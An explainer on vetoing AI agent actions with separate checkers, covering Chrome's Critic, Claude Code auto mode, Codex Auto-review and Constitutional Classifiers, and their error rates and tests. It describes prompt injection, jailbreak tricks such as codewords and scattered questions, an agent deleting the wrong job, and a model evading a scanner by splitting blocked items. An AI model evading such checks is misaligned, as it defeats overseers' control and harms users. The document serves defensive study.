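# Vetoing misaligned AI outputs after generation: what a checker catches, and what rejection and regeneration cost

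## What a veto after generation does, and how its errors are counted

A veto after generation controls an AI system by having a separate checker accept or reject its finished answers or chosen actions before they take effect. The checker can be a second language model, a trained classifier, a suite of software tests or a fixed rule. If the checker rejects an output, the system withholds it and may then try again, pass the request to another model or ask a person.

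Google's Chrome browser has a veto of this kind. Its agent, built on Gemini models, clicks and types on websites for the user. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes the component that checks the agent, the User Alignment Critic. A planning model reads the web page and proposes the next action, such as putting a T-shirt in the shopping cart. The Critic, a separate model, approves the action if it serves the user's stated goal and vetoes it if it doesn't. The planner uses feedback from the veto to make a new plan, and it can return control to the user if the failures repeat.

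Google added the Critic because the planner has to read whatever is on the page. A product review or an advertisement can contain text written to look like an instruction (indirect prompt injection), and a planner that treats this text as the user's request may buy something or send out private data. The Critic receives only metadata about the proposed action and no unfiltered page content, so an attacker cannot poison it directly from a web page. It also has less context than the planner, which Parker accepts, arguing that approving or rejecting one action is a simpler job.

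Parker's post does not report how often the Critic approves an action that the user would not have wanted, or how often it vetoes one that was fine. Google attacks its own agent with machine-made malicious sites and uses the success rate of those attacks to judge engineering changes. The post omits that rate too, and it would cover all of Chrome's defences together: the Critic, the limits on which sites the agent may touch, a detector for planted instructions, and the user's confirmation before a purchase or a message. The Decoder's *Google's new Chrome AI agent is supposed to book trips* reported that the agent reached paying subscribers in the United States in January 2026 under the name auto browse. In August, Berschadski (2026) presented the Critic to business customers in *Future Mode Part 2*, again without rates, and wrote that it vetoes a hijacked action "instantly". Taken literally,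 that means no hijacked action gets through, but the post offers no measurement to support this. Google probably has the means to measure it, since its *Mirror Dimension for Agents* describes thousands of simulated websites on which engineers can run auto browse repeatedly from the same starting state.

### The loop

Chrome's arrangement is one version of a general loop, which fits in a few lines.

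```
generator = main model
prompt    = request

repeat up to LIMIT times:
    output = generator(prompt)
    if checker accepts output:
        release output, and finish
    # rejected: the output has had no effect yet
    choose one:
        stop        -> return a refusal, and finish
        redraw      -> change nothing
        regenerate  -> add feedback to the prompt, or narrow what is allowed
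        fall back   -> generator = a different, usually weaker model
        escalate    -> hand the decision to a person, and finish

if LIMIT runs out: stop or escalate
```

Stopping is the simplest response to a veto, and sometimes the only one. In auto mode, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code ends the process after repeated denials if no user is there to ask (Anthropic, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*).

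A redraw is a new sample from the same generator on the same prompt. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied redraws in programming, where a model writes one solution after another until one passes a set of unit tests. They distinguish this from ranking, in which a system draws several candidates and picks the best. A checker can veto because it judges each candidate against a standard and can reject them all, whereas a ranker always picks one, even if every candidate is poor.

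Before an agent replaces a rejected action, the system gives it new information. In *When Actions Go Off-Task*, Ning, Jones and colleagues (2026) built DeAction, a checker for agents that operate a computer through its screen. When DeAction flags an action, it returns an explanation of what is wrong, which the agent uses to propose another. Their live experiments allowed three such corrections. ACCORD, a method that Jiang and colleagues describe in *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (2026), instead replaces the rejected attempt in the agent's history with evidence from a second model, up to three times per task. The second model can inspect the environment with read-only calls before it answers APPROVE or REJECT.

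A fallback model's output goes through the same check as any other. The limit on attempts also matters, because without one, a loop that only redraws or regenerates can end only when the checker accepts an output.

A veto acts on the generator's outputs without changing the generator, whereas training changes how often the generator produces misaligned outputs, as when Google trains Gemini on known attacks. Screening the prompt, or a web page that goes into it, happens before any output exists, so it requires predicting what the generator will do with the text. A checker can examine the output itself.

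### Four outcomes and four numbers

An output is misaligned if it departs from what the user authorised or from the rules the system is meant to follow. Ning and colleagues define aligned actions in a way that a person can apply step by step. An aligned action serves the user's instruction and nobody else's, has no unauthorised or unwanted consequences, and makes sense as a contribution to the task. A clumsy or failed attempt that meets these conditions still counts as aligned.

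The same action can therefore be right for one user and misaligned for another. Deleting a folder is fine if the user asked for that, but misaligned if the user only wanted a list of its contents. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues that harm depends on how the authority an agent exercises relates to the authority it has. It concludes that training cannot install this kind of safety in a model's weights, so someone has to enforce it at the point of action. This is a persuasive argument for having a checker, but it would go too far to claim that training makes no difference, because generators differ in how many misaligned actions they leave for the checker to catch. When Ning and colleagues attacked three undefended agents with planted instructions, the attacks succeeded in 32, 42 and 60 percent of cases.

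Once someone has decided which outputs are good, four numbers describe a single pass through the check:

- The base rate, *m*, is the share of the generator's raw outputs that are misaligned, either overall or on one particular prompt.
- The false-alarm rate, *α*, is the share of good outputs that the checker rejects.
- The miss rate, *β*, is the share of misaligned outputs that the checker accepts.
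- The acceptance probability, *s*, is the chance that the checker accepts any one output. It adds up the good outputs that pass and the misaligned ones that slip through: *s* = (1 − *m*)(1 − *α*) + *mβ*.

Papers often report other quantities, and readers have to calculate the miss rate and false-alarm rate from them. Ning and colleagues collected 2,264 steps from recordings of agents at work, and human annotators labelled 1,000 of them misaligned and 1,264 aligned. In its best setting, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Thinking, DeAction had a recall of 76.8 percent (the share of misaligned steps that it flagged) and a precision of 89.9 percent (the share of its flags that were correct). It therefore missed 23.2 percent of the misaligned steps. The 768 misaligned steps it flagged were 89.9 percent of all its flags, so it raised about 854 flags, of which about 86 were on aligned steps. Dividing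 86 by the 1,264 aligned steps gives a false-alarm rate of about 6.8 percent.

Suppose a checker with roughly these rates, *α* = 7 percent and *β* = 23 percent, reviews the outputs of a generator that goes wrong 5 percent of the time, a figure assumed for the arithmetic. Over 10,000 outputs, the count is as follows.

| | Good outputs | Misaligned outputs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker accepts | 8,835 released | 115 misses | 8,950 |
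| Checker rejects | 665 false alarms | 385 stopped | 1,050 |
| Total | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |

The acceptance probability is 0.895. The veto reduces the misaligned share of what users receive from 5 percent to 1.3 percent (115 of 8,950), but 63 percent of its rejections are of good outputs. On the benchmark, with nearly the same error rates, only about 10 percent of flags were on good steps, because 44 percent of the benchmark's steps are misaligned, compared with 5 percent of the imagined generator's outputs. Precision on the benchmark is therefore a poor guide to precision in a deployment with a different base rate. *α* and *β* carry over better, but they may also change. Ning and colleagues gathered their misaligned steps from successful attacks and from deviations they inserted into normal runs, and a deployed generator's errors may be easier or harder to spot.

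Two counting choices can change all of these figures. The first is which outputs count as misaligned. Of the 1,000 misaligned steps in the benchmark, 228 were harmless but irrelevant to the task, such as opening an unrelated application. An operator who cares only about harm would count those steps as good outputs, and each rejection of one as a false alarm instead of a success. The second is how to count outputs that never reach the checker. ACCORD withholds only code that calls a sensitive function, and the rest runs unexamined. A misaligned action in the unexamined code takes effect just as if the checker had approved it, so it should count as a miss if *β* is to describe the whole system.

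### "False positive" has two opposite meanings

Papers that report error rates use "false positive" in two opposite senses. In work on safety classifiers, a false positive is a good output that the checker rejects. In work on verifiers, which check whether an answer or a program is correct, it is a wrong answer that the checker accepts. Both usages fit the ordinary meaning of a positive test, since safety classifiers test for problems and verifiers test for correctness.

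Anthropic uses the safety sense, so its false-positive rate is the share of benign actions that the classifier blocks, and its false-negative rate is the share of dangerous actions that it lets through. Ning and colleagues also use this sense, with misaligned actions as the positive class. The opposite convention is just as common. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of verifiers that assign rewards during language model training. They define a false positive as rewarding an incorrect response and a false negative as rejecting a correct one. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026), on finding flaws in such verifiers before training begins, uses the same definitions. Work on verification does not always follow this convention, however. In *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which is about using one language model to verify another's proofs in economic theory, a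 false positive is a mistaken objection to sound work, as in the safety sense.

Confusion over the term "false positive" can reverse a reader's judgement of a checker. Gupta and Joshi cite AceMath-7B-RM, a model for scoring mathematical answers, which accepted only 2.0 percent of wrong answers on one group's test sets but rejected 39.2 percent of correct ones. The 2.0 percent was given as its false-positive rate, which someone used to safety classifiers would take to mean that it rarely rejects a good answer. From here on, a rejected good output is a *false alarm* and an accepted misaligned output is a *miss*, whichever term the source used. For a verifier, a miss is an accepted wrong answer.

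Even after the terms are translated, it can be unclear what a percentage is a share of. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) reports that a language-model verifier made 168 misses and 81 false alarms on 500 mathematics problems. (A typical false alarm, from a rule-based checker in the same paper, was the rejection of 0.028672 where the answer key had the equal fraction 448/15625.) The paper gives the verifier's errors as 33.6 and 16.2 percent, which are shares of all 500 answers. The miss rate is a share of the wrong answers alone. At least 81 answers were right, so at most 419 were wrong, and the miss rate was at least 40 percent. Similarly, at least 168 answers were wrong, so at most 332 were right, and the false-alarm rate was at least 24 percent.

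*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which studies classifiers that guard a deployed model against jailbreaks (prompts crafted to get past its safeguards), compares false alarms by the refusal rate on production traffic. This rate is the share of all traffic that the system refuses, 1 − *s*, so it includes correct refusals. It is nearly equal to the false-alarm rate if misaligned outputs are very rare, but not in the count over 10,000 above, where the checker refuses 10.5 percent of all outputs and has a false-alarm rate of 7 percent. Stroebl and colleagues mostly study what share of the programs that passed the tests are wrong. This share is *mβ*/*s*, which depends on the generator as well as on the tests.

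### How much gets through, and how much good output is lost

Evaluating a veto requires measuring both how much misaligned output the system still releases and how much good output it loses or delays. A checker could score perfectly on the first measure by rejecting everything, or on the second by accepting everything.

Real checkers can come close to these extremes. Ning and colleagues also tested InferAct, an earlier method that guesses from an agent's actions which task it is pursuing and compares the guess with the user's instruction. Running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, InferAct missed only 4 percent of the misaligned steps, while DeAction missed 26 percent on the same model. But InferAct also rejected about 81 percent of the aligned steps, compared with about 8 percent for DeAction, when precision is converted into a false-alarm rate as before. The usual summary score, F1, combines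 precision and recall. It is 64.3 for InferAct and 80.4 for DeAction, but these scores alone don't show how often each checker rejects aligned steps.

Measuring false alarms and misses also requires different data. Anthropic measured false alarms, the friction that remains for users, on 10,000 tool calls from its employees' ordinary work. It measured misses, the risk that remains, on separate collections of dangerous actions. Ordinary work includes too few misaligned actions to estimate misses well, and false alarms can't be measured on a collection that contains only dangerous actions.

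If the loop stops after a false alarm, the good output is lost and the user gets nothing. If it redraws or regenerates, the user may well get another good output a round later, after extra time and computation. Accepted outputs are delayed too, because the checker has to judge them first. In the live runs by Ning and colleagues, the checker's own reasoning took 7.2 of the 28.1 seconds in an average step.

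## Choosing what the checker judges and what it is shown

How often a checker errs depends on how capable it is, how much of the generator's work each verdict covers, and what else the checker can read before giving that verdict. The designer chooses the last two. A verdict can cover a text, a single action, an exchange (a prompt and its answer) or a whole run of actions.

### Texts and exchanges

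A checker that reads only the finished text can recognise dangerous instructions in plain language and decode some disguises. Base64, for example, is a standard way of writing data as letters and digits, and anyone can decode it without seeing the prompt. The checker fails when decoding the output requires information from the prompt. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes attackers who got a model to refer to chemical reagents as "food flavorings". An answer about food flavorings looks harmless unless the checker has also read the request that set up the code.

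Anthropic's earlier system used separate classifiers for prompts and answers. Attackers got past the pair by scattering a forbidden question across a computer program and asking the model to piece it together and disguise the reply. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, from January 2026, Anthropic's researchers replaced both with a single exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and then the answer, in batches, as the model writes it. This veto comes during generation, because a flag cuts off the rest of the answer.

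To compare the two systems, the researchers had red-teamers (people who attack a system to test it) look for strategies to extract answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A strategy counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five questions. The red-teamers found 13 vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the old system and 2 in 226,000 against the new one, so the rate per query fell by about half.

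This result supports judging the whole exchange, but less firmly than the halved vulnerability rate suggests. At the old system's rate, 226,000 queries would have turned up about four vulnerabilities, and chance would produce two or fewer roughly one time in five. The exchange classifier was also a larger model than the old answer classifier, so its size may explain part of the improvement. A later version that also read whole exchanges, tested with newer models and different questions, had 5 vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries. This rate is almost the same as the first exchange classifier's, so luck is a less likely explanation for the improvement.

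### Actions and runs of actions

For an agent, the natural unit to check is the action, such as a command, a purchase or a message. A checker can often judge an action's effect without knowing what prompted it, but the designer still has to define where an action begins and ends. In Claude Code's auto mode, where a classifier approves commands in place of the user, Anthropic treats a chain of shell commands as one action. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier must judge what the script does. Otherwise an agent could get a destructive command approved by wrapping it in a harmless one.

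Some misaligned plans consist of steps that each look acceptable. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work unattended for long periods. When a scanner blocked something the model was trying to use, the model split the blocked item into pieces the scanner did not recognise and reassembled them later. After this and other incidents, OpenAI paused access to the model and added a monitor that reads the whole run so far and can halt the session until the user reviews it.

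OpenAI then replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be of low severity. However, OpenAI gives no rates, and the model did not necessarily misbehave in the same way in each replay. A monitor that judges a whole run also can't stop the steps that took effect before a pattern became visible, only those that come after.

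### How auto mode reaches a verdict

In its manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before it runs a command or edits a file. Users accepted 93 percent of these requests, according to Anthropic, which worried that people stop paying attention to what they approve. Auto mode, as Anthropic described it in March 2026, gives the decision to a model. The design starts from four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action:

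- **Overeagerness.** The agent works towards the user's goal but goes further than the user would allow, for instance by using a password it happened to find.
- **Honest mistakes.** The agent misjudges how far an action reaches, and deletes a shared resource as if it were a test copy.
- **Prompt injection.** Instructions planted in a file or web page redirect the agent to an attacker's task.
- **A misaligned model.** The agent pursues a goal of its own, which Anthropic says it does not currently see in practice.

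The classifier does not have to work out the cause, because the remedy in each case is to block the action. Anthropic tuned it for overeagerness and honest mistakes, because it had real examples of both. In one example, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched a computing cluster, picked the job with the closest name and tried to delete it.

Most actions never reach the classifier, because Anthropic sorts them into three tiers:

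1. Tools that cannot change anything, such as those for reading and searching files, run at once, and so does anything the user's own settings allow. Auto mode suspends permissions broad enough to run arbitrary code, since these would let the most damaging commands skip the check.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run unexamined, because the user can review them afterwards through version control. In its current documentation, Anthropic makes an exception for certain protected files.
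3. Everything else goes to the classifier. This includes shell commands, web requests, changes outside the project and the launch of subagents, which are further agents that take on part of the task.

Misaligned edits inside the project folder therefore count as misses, like misaligned actions in the code that ACCORD leaves unexamined.

The classifier is a language model, originally Claude Sonnet 4.6 and now Sonnet 5 by default. It is first asked whether to block the action, and it answers yes or no without reasoning, under an instruction to err towards blocking. If it answers no, the action runs. Otherwise, it reviews the same material again with an instruction to reason carefully, and blocks the action only if it reaches the same answer.

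Following its prompt, the classifier first checks the action against the blocking rules, then looks for an exception, then considers what the user intended. The default rules cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting outside code or services, and bypassing review on shared systems. The classifier must treat anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. For example, a request to "clean up my branches" does not authorise deleting a batch of them, and "can we fix this?" is treated as a question, not as permission to make the fix.

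Anthropic has since divided the blocking rules into soft denials, which an exception or the user's explicit instruction can lift, and hard denials, which cannot be lifted either way. The instruction has to describe the exact action. "Force-push this branch" authorises a force-push, which overwrites a project's recorded history, but "clean up the repo" does not. The built-in hard denial covers sending code or secrets to an outside party. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a user who wants to do this must leave auto mode or run the command personally.

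### What the classifier reads

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, which are the commands and requests the agent issues. Claude Code strips out the agent's prose and the tool outputs.

The agent's prose is left out because it can contain arguments for the action. A claim that the user had implicitly approved something earlier might sway the classifier whether or not it was true. Tool results are left out because they can contain hostile text, which is also why Google keeps page content away from Chrome's Critic. The classifier can often judge an action without them. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that reads a file telling it to post the project's secret settings to a web address, and tries to do so. The classifier never reads the file, but sending secrets to an outside address goes against the user's intent whatever prompted it.

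Withholding tool results from the classifier protects the classifier but not the agent, which still reads any hostile text in them and may respond with an action that looks normal. A separate probe therefore scans incoming results and warns the agent about suspicious ones. Leaving out the agent's reasoning also discards evidence, since a harmless-looking action may have a bad purpose that only the reasoning reveals. Anthropic leaves that case to separate monitoring of the model's chain of thought.

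In Anthropic's tests, the classifier did worse on a set of real overeager actions when it also read the agent's prose and the tool results. Anthropic suspects that the extra text made the transcript harder to follow and gave the agent more opportunity to present its actions favourably. When the classifier read only tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions of any version, but it blocked things that users had clearly asked for, because it couldn't see their requests. This evidence is thin. The set held 52 actions when Anthropic published its results, so each one changes the score by about two percentage points, and Anthropic gives no scores for the alternatives.

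The main drawback of the chosen input is that the classifier cannot determine where a detail came from. For example, if the agent tries to cancel "job abc123", which the user never mentioned, it may have found that name in a query or made it up. Anthropic accepts this limitation in return for resistance to planted instructions.

Later versions restore some of the missing context through channels that Claude Code controls. Before running a command that could discard unsaved changes, Claude Code checks whether there are any and gives the classifier the result. The classifier also takes into account whether code is being sent to a public or a private destination. Anthropic added much of this after Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, found attacks that got through, and the classifier missed fewer attacks afterwards. Sometimes the agent or the user has to supply the context. If a command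 would delete the folder a variable points to, and the variable's value isn't in the classifier's input, the classifier blocks the command until the agent writes out the path or the user names it.

Claude Code now also gives the classifier the contents of CLAUDE.md, a file of instructions for the project. This may weaken the protection a little. Anthropic does not let the classifier take its rules from settings files stored in a project, because a downloaded project's settings could then grant it permissions. A downloaded project can also include a CLAUDE.md file, so the same worry seems to apply.

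The user's instructions can also disappear from the checker's input. If a user tells Claude Code "don't push", the classifier blocks pushes that the default rules would allow. But it rereads that instruction from the transcript at every check, so it stops applying it if Claude Code removes the message when shortening a long conversation. For a firm guarantee, Anthropic recommends a written deny rule, which takes effect before the classifier runs.

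Subagents create a similar problem. The main agent's instructions to a subagent appear in the transcript as user messages, so everything the subagent does can look authorised. The classifier therefore checks the task before the subagent starts, while it can still compare the task with the user's actual request. It also checks each action the subagent takes, and reviews the whole history at the end in case hostile text took over the subagent partway through. If this final review raises a flag, the only effect is a warning attached to the subagent's report.

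### A checker that reads tool results

Auto-review, the checker for OpenAI's coding agent Codex, reads much more. By default, Codex runs in a sandbox where it can read files, edit within a designated folder and run local commands, but cannot use the network. Auto-review does not examine actions within those limits. When Codex needs to go beyond them, it has to ask for permission, and Auto-review, a second agent, answers in place of the user. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer.

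The reviewer is separate from the main agent because OpenAI optimises the main agent to complete tasks, which creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as an obstacle. The reviewer, which runs on GPT-5.4 Thinking at a low reasoning setting, decides only whether the proposed action should run. It considers the user's intent and can approve a risky action that the user explicitly requested.

OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation lists what the reviewer typically receives. The auto mode column below describes the review requests that Claude Code itself sends. In many sessions, a check on Anthropic's servers now replaces those requests.

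| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| User's messages | Yes | Yes |
| Tool calls | Yes, except read-only lookups | Relevant ones |
| Tool results | No | Relevant ones |
| Agent's prose | No | Updates shown to the user |
| Agent's hidden reasoning | No | No |
| Further evidence | Selected facts from Claude Code, and CLAUDE.md | Read-only checks by the reviewer, used rarely |

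The Codex reviewer could confirm that "job abc123" came from a query because it can read the query's result. Text from a hostile web page can reach the reviewer the same way. Trębacz and colleagues report that during red-teaming the reviewer approved some commands it should not have, though they don't say whether tool results caused these errors. They also warn that Auto-review does not protect against a model that strategically hides its intent. Such a model could write a request that looks benign, or do damage inside the sandbox.

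Outside text can mislead a checker into rejecting good actions. *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) tested AgentWatcher, a monitor that reasons about the external text that influenced an agent's action. When that text agreed with the user, AgentWatcher flagged 4 of 24 authorised actions and 21 of 24 unauthorised ones. When the text conflicted with the user, it flagged all 48 actions, authorised or not. In a separate evaluation, turning the monitor on cut the attack success rate from 16 percent to zero, but it also cut the agent's utility on its tasks from 60 to 28 percent. These are small tests of one monitor in one setup, and the paper does not claim that every monitor of this kind would fail.

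Extra context has also helped. When OpenAI trained a model to review code, giving it tools to search the whole repository and run the code improved both recall and precision. The two findings are compatible because the checkers judge different things. A code reviewer judges whether a program works, and the rest of the repository is evidence about that, whereas a checker like auto mode's judges whether the user authorised an action. A web page cannot give that authorisation, and an attacker may have written it.

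### Checking in two stages

Auto mode's quick first answer saves computation, since the slower reasoning runs only on actions that the first answer flagged. Adding a second stage also changes the error rates. Let *α*₁ and *β*₁ be the false-alarm and miss rates of the first stage. Let *α*₂ be the share of its false alarms that the second stage upholds, and *β*₂ the share of the misaligned outputs it flagged that the second stage lets through. If the system rejects an output only when both stages reject it, then:

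*α* = *α*₁*α*₂

*β* = *β*₁ + (1 − *β*₁)*β*₂

The second stage reviews only the outputs that the first stage flagged, so it can clear good outputs flagged by mistake but can't catch misaligned ones that the first stage passed. The combined false-alarm rate is therefore at most the first stage's, and the combined miss rate is at least the first stage's.

The table applies this to two invented checkers whose errors are independent. It also covers the opposite rule, under which either checker alone can reject an output. The second checker must then examine every output the first one accepted.

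| | False-alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| First checker alone | 10% | 5% |
| Second checker alone | 5% | 10% |
| Reject only if both reject | 0.5% | 14.5% |
| Reject if either rejects | 14.5% | 0.5% |

Under the "both" rule, it makes sense to tune the first stage towards blocking, as Anthropic did. In auto mode, the second stage cuts false alarms from 8.5 to 0.4 percent but raises misses of real overeager actions from 6.6 to 17 percent.

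Real checkers' errors are rarely independent. If two stages tend to raise the same false alarms, the second removes few of them. In auto mode, the drop in false alarms shows that careful reasoning in the second stage clears most of them, even though both stages get the same input and differ only in the final instruction. But reasoning cannot supply a fact that is missing from the input.

The production system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* uses a different kind of first stage, a linear probe. The probe reads the generator's activations, the internal numbers the model computes as it processes each token (a word or part of a word). It multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the exchange is harmful. Because the model has already computed the activations, the probe adds almost no computation.

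When training the probe, the researchers averaged its scores over 16 tokens at a time, so that one odd word would not get a whole answer flagged. The training labels applied to entire exchanges, but a harmful exchange may begin harmlessly. Their training method therefore gives most weight to the passages that the probe scores as most suspicious, and does not penalise it for giving a harmless opening a low score.

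When the probe's score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a stronger classifier, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 trained for this job. During a month of production traffic, it sent about 5.5 percent of exchanges. Because a flag from the probe leads to a second check rather than directly to a refusal, the researchers could set the threshold low.

The system bases its final decision on a weighted sum of the two raw scores, with a weight of 0.55 on the probe's and 0.45 on the classifier's. A very high probe score can therefore lead the system to reject an exchange even when the classifier leans towards accepting it. An exchange that the probe accepts still never reaches the classifier.

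Mixing the scores helps because the probe and the classifier tend to err on different cases. On transcripts of red-team attacks, two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other more closely than the probe's scores agreed with a separate classifier's. The probe and a small classifier together let through fewer attacks than either did alone, and fewer than a pair of separate classifiers. The researchers chose the weights for each pair on the same data they used to score it, which inflates every combination's results, but equal weights did nearly as well for the probe and the small classifier. A probe needs access to the generator's activations, so a company that uses another firm's model through an ordinary text interface has to build both stages without one.

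## Measuring how much the checker misses and how much good output it rejects

The two-stage formulas need measured rates, and those rates depend heavily on which outputs a team uses to test the checker. Published miss rates for Claude Code's auto mode alone range from under 6 percent to 81 percent. The two extremes date from within about two months of each other, so changes to the classifier probably explain little of the difference. Most of it comes from how each team chose its test actions.

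### Assembling and labelling the outputs

Measuring both kinds of error takes six steps:

1. Collect real misaligned outputs from incident logs, actions that users refused and problems that someone noticed later.
2. Draw a random sample of ordinary traffic.
3. Write or generate attacks of the kinds that ordinary use rarely produces.
4. Have people label every output as good or misaligned without seeing the checker's verdict.
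5. Run the whole system on each set, including any route by which outputs skip the checker.
6. Report *α* and *β* separately for each set, with an interval around each.

A measured false-alarm rate depends on which calls are counted. *SWE-BENIGN* (2026), a dataset for measuring false alarms, contains 4,000 tool calls drawn at random from 95,748 that Claude Code made for real developers who had switched off permission prompts. Only 2,110 of the 4,000 would reach a reviewer under auto mode's routing rules, because the rest are file reads or edits inside the project. The false-alarm rate per tool call is therefore about half the rate per reviewed call, and readers could misjudge a published figure by a factor of two if it doesn't specify which rate it is. The dataset also excludes transcripts above a length limit. This removed only 2 percent of the calls, but in the wider data a monitor blocked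 such calls nearly twice as often as the rest (2.2 percent against 1.2).

The 4,000 calls come from 61 users, and the five heaviest users account for half of the pool. Calls from the same user resemble each other, so a confidence interval has to treat users or sessions as the units, which makes it wider than one that treats the calls as independent. The dataset's makers warn against reporting the block rate on these calls as a deployed checker's false-alarm rate. They describe the calls as benign, but the calls have not yet been labeled for harm, so some blocks may be correct.

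Labelling needs a written rule for what counts as authorised. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) tested models on 2,643 synthetic tool calls with blind labels for 28 rules, and kept part of the set sealed. (Beno works for a vendor, Agent Approve.) Writing out each rule's boundary as examples and counterexamples raised one model's recall from 89.3 to 98.2 percent and cut the share of clean actions it interrupted from 30.6 to 4.8 percent. The model did not change, so many of its first errors came from rules that left the boundary unclear.

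A test prompt can also count as permission for the action the checker is meant to block. *Ajar* (2026), a comparison of agent defences, tested auto mode on particular calls by putting each one in the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, so that Claude Code would propose it. When the same instruction was in the user's message instead, auto mode allowed every call, presumably because the classifier treats the user's messages as evidence of permission. Auto mode's score also covers only the calls that the agent agreed to issue, so it is based on fewer calls than the other defences' scores.

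### Auto mode's figures of March 2026

Anthropic published error rates on three sets when it described auto mode in March 2026.

| Test set | Error | After stage one | After both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tool calls from employees' ordinary work | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

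The second stage's own error rates follow from the formulas for two-stage checking:

*α*₂ = 0.4 / 8.5 ≈ 5%

*β*₂ = (17 − 6.6) / (100 − 6.6) ≈ 11%

The second stage therefore upholds about 5 percent of the false flags it receives. If all 10,000 ordinary calls were good, the first stage flagged 850 of them and the second stage cleared all but 40. The second stage also releases about 11 percent of the true flags on real overeager actions and 4 percent of those on synthetic attempts. The first stage had flagged about three fifths of the real overeager actions that eventually got through.

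The 17 percent comes from about nine misses. The 95 percent interval, which is the range of true rates reasonably compatible with that count, runs from roughly 9 to 30 percent by Wilson's method and from 8 to 30 percent by the more cautious Clopper–Pearson method. The first stage's 6.6 percent doesn't match a whole number of misses in 52, since three would be 5.8 percent and four would be 7.7. It may be an average over several runs, but Anthropic doesn't explain it.

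The interval accounts only for random sampling error. Anthropic collected the 52 actions from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so overeager actions that nobody noticed are missing. It also used this set to tune the first stage, so the 6.6 percent miss rate is probably lower than it would be on new cases. The 1,000 synthetic attempts give a narrower interval, about 4 to 7 percent, but it applies only to attacks generated the same way. These attempts, many of them disguised, include web requests carrying sensitive data, pushes to untrusted code repositories and passwords embedded in web addresses.

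The 40 false alarms in 10,000 calls give an interval of 0.3 to 0.5 percent for the false-alarm rate if the calls were independent. Anthropic does not say whether the 10,000 include calls that skip the classifier. If they do, in the same proportion as in *SWE-BENIGN*, the false-alarm rate among reviewed calls would be nearly 0.8 percent.

Low miss rates take many more cases to establish. If the true miss rate is *β*, the chance of seeing no misses in *n* independent cases is (1 − *β*)ⁿ. With a miss rate of 1 percent and 300 cases, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. To claim a miss rate under 1 percent with 95 percent confidence, a developer therefore needs to test about 300 misaligned outputs and find no misses. A single miss raises the requirement to about 475. As a rule of thumb, zero errors in *n* cases rules out rates above 3/*n* at 95 percent confidence.

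A perfect score on a small sample can make a detector look better than it is. *CertClaim* (2026) tested detectors that check whether a coding service runs the model it claims to run. One raised no false alarms on 42 honest services and another raised none on 84, but the paper's intervals for their false-alarm rates reach up to 8.4 and 4.3 percent. These limits are slightly higher than the rule of thumb gives because the intervals are two-sided.

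### Danger recognised, consent misread

Anthropic examined auto mode's misses and found that in most of them the classifier had correctly identified the danger, such as a force-push or a deletion, but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. In one pattern, the user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, a set of code changes submitted for review), and the classifier treated this as permission for a force-push that the user never mentioned. In another, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the classifier applied that approval to the new one. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewriting the classifier's prompt, but every fix it found had drawbacks that outweighed its benefits.

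This is consistent with the figures for the second stage. The first stage answers quickly, which gives the classifier little opportunity to justify an approval, whereas careful reasoning gives it time to find something in the transcript that resembles consent. The same reasoning clears the great majority of false alarms, partly by finding genuine consent. A designer who tells the second stage to discount weak evidence of consent should therefore expect some false alarms to return.

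### The tests of August 2026

Anthropic published a second round of results when it made auto mode the default on most of its paid plans. It hired testers through a research vendor, worked with Apollo Research on a pilot, and commissioned an evaluation from Trajectory Labs. Outsiders took part in all three tests, but Anthropic published the figures.

The 1,053 paid testers worked in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. The testers refused it 143 times (13.6 percent), and auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89 percent). Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers refused only 6 of the 116 that auto mode let through. The testers' attention also faded, and their refusal rate fell from about 17 percent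 early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

This is strong evidence that people who click through prompts are poor checkers, at least when they have nothing of their own at stake. It is weaker evidence about auto mode's miss rate, because Anthropic does not report how many different commands the study used. If there were only a few, the 116 misses may be the same few commands missed repeatedly. The commands were also clearly dangerous, while overeager actions in real sessions often aren't. The comparison also doesn't count false alarms.

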